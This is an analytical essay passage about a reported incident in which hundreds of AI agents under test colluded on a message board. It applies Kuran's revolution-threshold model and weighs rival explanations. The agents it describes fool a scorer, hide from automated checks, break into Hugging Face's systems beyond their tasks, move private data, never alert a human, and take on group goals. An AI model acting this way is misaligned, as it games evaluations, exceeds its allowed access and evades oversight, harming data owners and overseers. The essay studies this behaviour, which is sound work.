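Agents usually knew that the attack was outside their task. One gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". The mention of peers could mean that their conduct made the attack seem more acceptable, or only more likely to work. This one sentence also can't show whether the agent would have continued if its task had been impossible but no peers had joined.

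Other agents refused to join the attack. According to OpenAI, one called it "clearly unethical", and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. The agents involved in the attack also had scruples. When one suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to request access, another objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first dropped the idea. Some values still affected what agents did, but they rarely stopped the attack itself. Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

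### Kuran's model of hidden preferences

At 06:00 on 11 July, about 20 percent of the 533 agents were working on the attack. Ten hours later, the attack dominated the board and nearly all the agents had joined. This rise could be a cascade of the kind the economist Timur Kuran described in *Sparks and Prairie Fires*, a 1989 article on revolutions.

Kuran starts from the fact that people under a repressive government often hide what they want. Someone may despise the government but praise it in public, because open opposition is dangerous. The danger falls as more people protest, so each person has a point at which protesting becomes worthwhile. This gives a reason for the thresholds in Granovetter's model. In a simple version, let *d* be what a person gains by opposing the government openly, *C* the penalty for doing so alone, and *x* the share of people already in opposition. If the expected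 penalty is *C*(1 − *x*), the person joins when

$$x \ge 1 - \frac{d}{C}$$

With *d* = 4 and *C* = 10, this person waits until 60 percent of the population has joined. If the government weakens and *C* falls to 5, the person joins once 20 percent have. A small protest can now set off a large one, even though nobody's wishes have changed. Because wishes stay hidden until people act on them, the revolution surprises everyone, including many who take part.

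If the same process occurred on the message board, the rules of the test would take the place of the government. Agents would have wanted to break the rules from the start but held back until they saw enough others doing so. The first attackers would then have drawn in agents with slightly higher thresholds, and so on, until over 90 percent had joined.

The pace of the rise is at least compatible with this. The rise took hours, whereas copies of one model with identical thresholds should have switched almost together, as soon as they learned that enough others had joined. The estimate of ten hours may be too long, but if 100 agents joined in the busiest hour, the roughly 370 newcomers from the group of 533 would have needed almost four hours even at that rate. The agents may therefore have had different thresholds, perhaps because they had different tasks and budgets. Or they may have had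 the same threshold but learned at different times that enough others had joined.

The rise alone can't show that agents influenced one another, because independent decisions can produce a similar curve. Suppose *t* is the number of hours since 06:00. If each new participant makes others more likely to join, the share *x* might follow

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = 0.25 \times 36^{\,t/10}$$

If agents instead join independently as they come across the news, the share that hasn't joined might shrink at a steady rate:

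$$1 - x = 0.8 \times 8^{-t/10}$$

Both formulas start at 20 percent and reach 90 percent after ten hours. Halfway through, the mutual-influence formula gives 60 percent and the independent-joining formula gives 72 percent. They differ more in when agents join fastest, which is shortly before 10:00 under mutual influence and at 06:00 under independent joining. Wijk and colleagues put the busiest hour between the two, at about 08:00 to 09:00, but they also describe hundreds of agents turning to the attack around noon, and they had to reconstruct the times. The timing therefore doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

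Kuran's model fits worse in another respect, because the agents were not hiding their wish to cheat from one another. They had discussed methods on the board since its first hours, and by 10 July most messages concerned ways to fool the scorer. They tried to hide things mainly from automated checks. An agent that had openly planned to cheat for two days didn't need to see others join in before admitting that it wanted to.

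Agents may have hidden their objections from their peers. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope or questioned whether it was ethical, then took part. In Kuran's terms, the board could have played the role of the government, with doubters keeping quiet because everyone around them seemed to approve. Researchers could test this by comparing how often agents objected in their private reasoning and on the board. A large gap would support this version of the model, especially if agents objected more openly after seeing another agent do so. At least some agents did speak up, since OpenAI reports open refusals.

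### Opportunity, impossible tasks and shared training

The simplest explanation for the timing is that agents had a new opportunity. Early that morning, one of them found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and another confirmed and shared it. Participation began to climb soon afterwards. Most of these agents could not have carried out the same attack the day before, unlike Kuran's citizens, who could have protested earlier but did not dare to. Contact between agents still mattered because they learned of the discovery from one another, but they could share that information without spreading a value.

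Shared circumstances explain a good deal about which agents were on the board. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to take part when OpenAI let them reason for longer. An agent with an impossible problem, a large reasoning budget and no safe way to give up had strong reason to look for other options.

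Impossible tasks help explain why agents wanted to cheat, but they don't explain as well why agents were willing to help others cheat. The agents' training may matter more there. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes this taught them to collaborate in general. It found that even without the tool, they occasionally improvised communication channels during training. Training then reinforced this behaviour, and serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, became more common. So the agents may already have been inclined to treat other agents as colleagues before they used the board.

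An accident provides some evidence for this. In early July, OpenAI erased a message board that agents had built, while repairing the system that held it. When testing resumed, agents started two new boards within about five hours of each other, and the founder of the second did not know about the first. They could not have got the idea from messages on the old board, so the practice must have come from their training, their circumstances or both. This doesn't rule out cultural transmission altogether, because the habit of using such boards may have passed from earlier agents into the model's weights through training.

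The agents' conduct also depended heavily on their surroundings. OpenAI later measured how readily its models would break into infrastructure during this kind of test, and found that giving them the standing instructions and surrounding program that its customers use could make this more than 100 times less likely. The agents' willingness to break in was strong in that particular test, but it varied too much with the setting to be much of a disposition.

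### Was it an ideology?

OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns that contributed to the incident. Some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began pursuing whatever might be useful to the group. One remarked that it had drifted from its original exercise into work for the "swarm". We would not expect this change in goals if the agents had only been exchanging tips.

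*The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, offers a rival explanation that doesn't involve ideology. On this view, training rewards agents for completing tasks, so they come to want to succeed at the current task, repeat what has worked before, and gain abilities that make them more successful in general. Such an agent would join a group that promised to help it cheat, and would help improve the group's tools because it might need them later. This explanation fits the 97 out of 100 agents that wanted to know about the scoring. It fits less well with the agents that risked their own runs while they still had a large budget, unless their training to collaborate led them to treat helping others as part of the task.

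The agents shared some ingredients of an ideology. They believed that pooling their knowledge would help them all, they valued contributions to the group, and they had rules about holds, vetoes and keeping one's word. They also acted on these, whereas the memory scores in *Mind Viruses* can't establish that agents acted on their beliefs. But the beliefs and rules mostly concerned how to get one job done, and agents could follow them for the same reasons that people follow the rules of a building site. "Work culture" describes this better than "ideology". The idea that an agent owes the collective a sacrifice comes closest to an ideology, but agents seem to have acted on it mostly when they thought they had little to lose.

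An experiment could test whether that idea itself changes what agents do. Researchers could give copies of one model the same impossible tasks in a properly isolated setting, with a board that was empty, contained only technical notes, or contained the same notes plus appeals to the collective. Each agent could then help the others by accepting a lower score for itself, and the researchers would vary how likely each agent was to pass. If the appeals changed only the behaviour of agents that were bound to fail, they would be little more than requests for spare effort. If agents with a good chance of passing also gave up that chance more often, and kept doing so in unrelated tasks after a reset, the appeals would have changed their dispositions.
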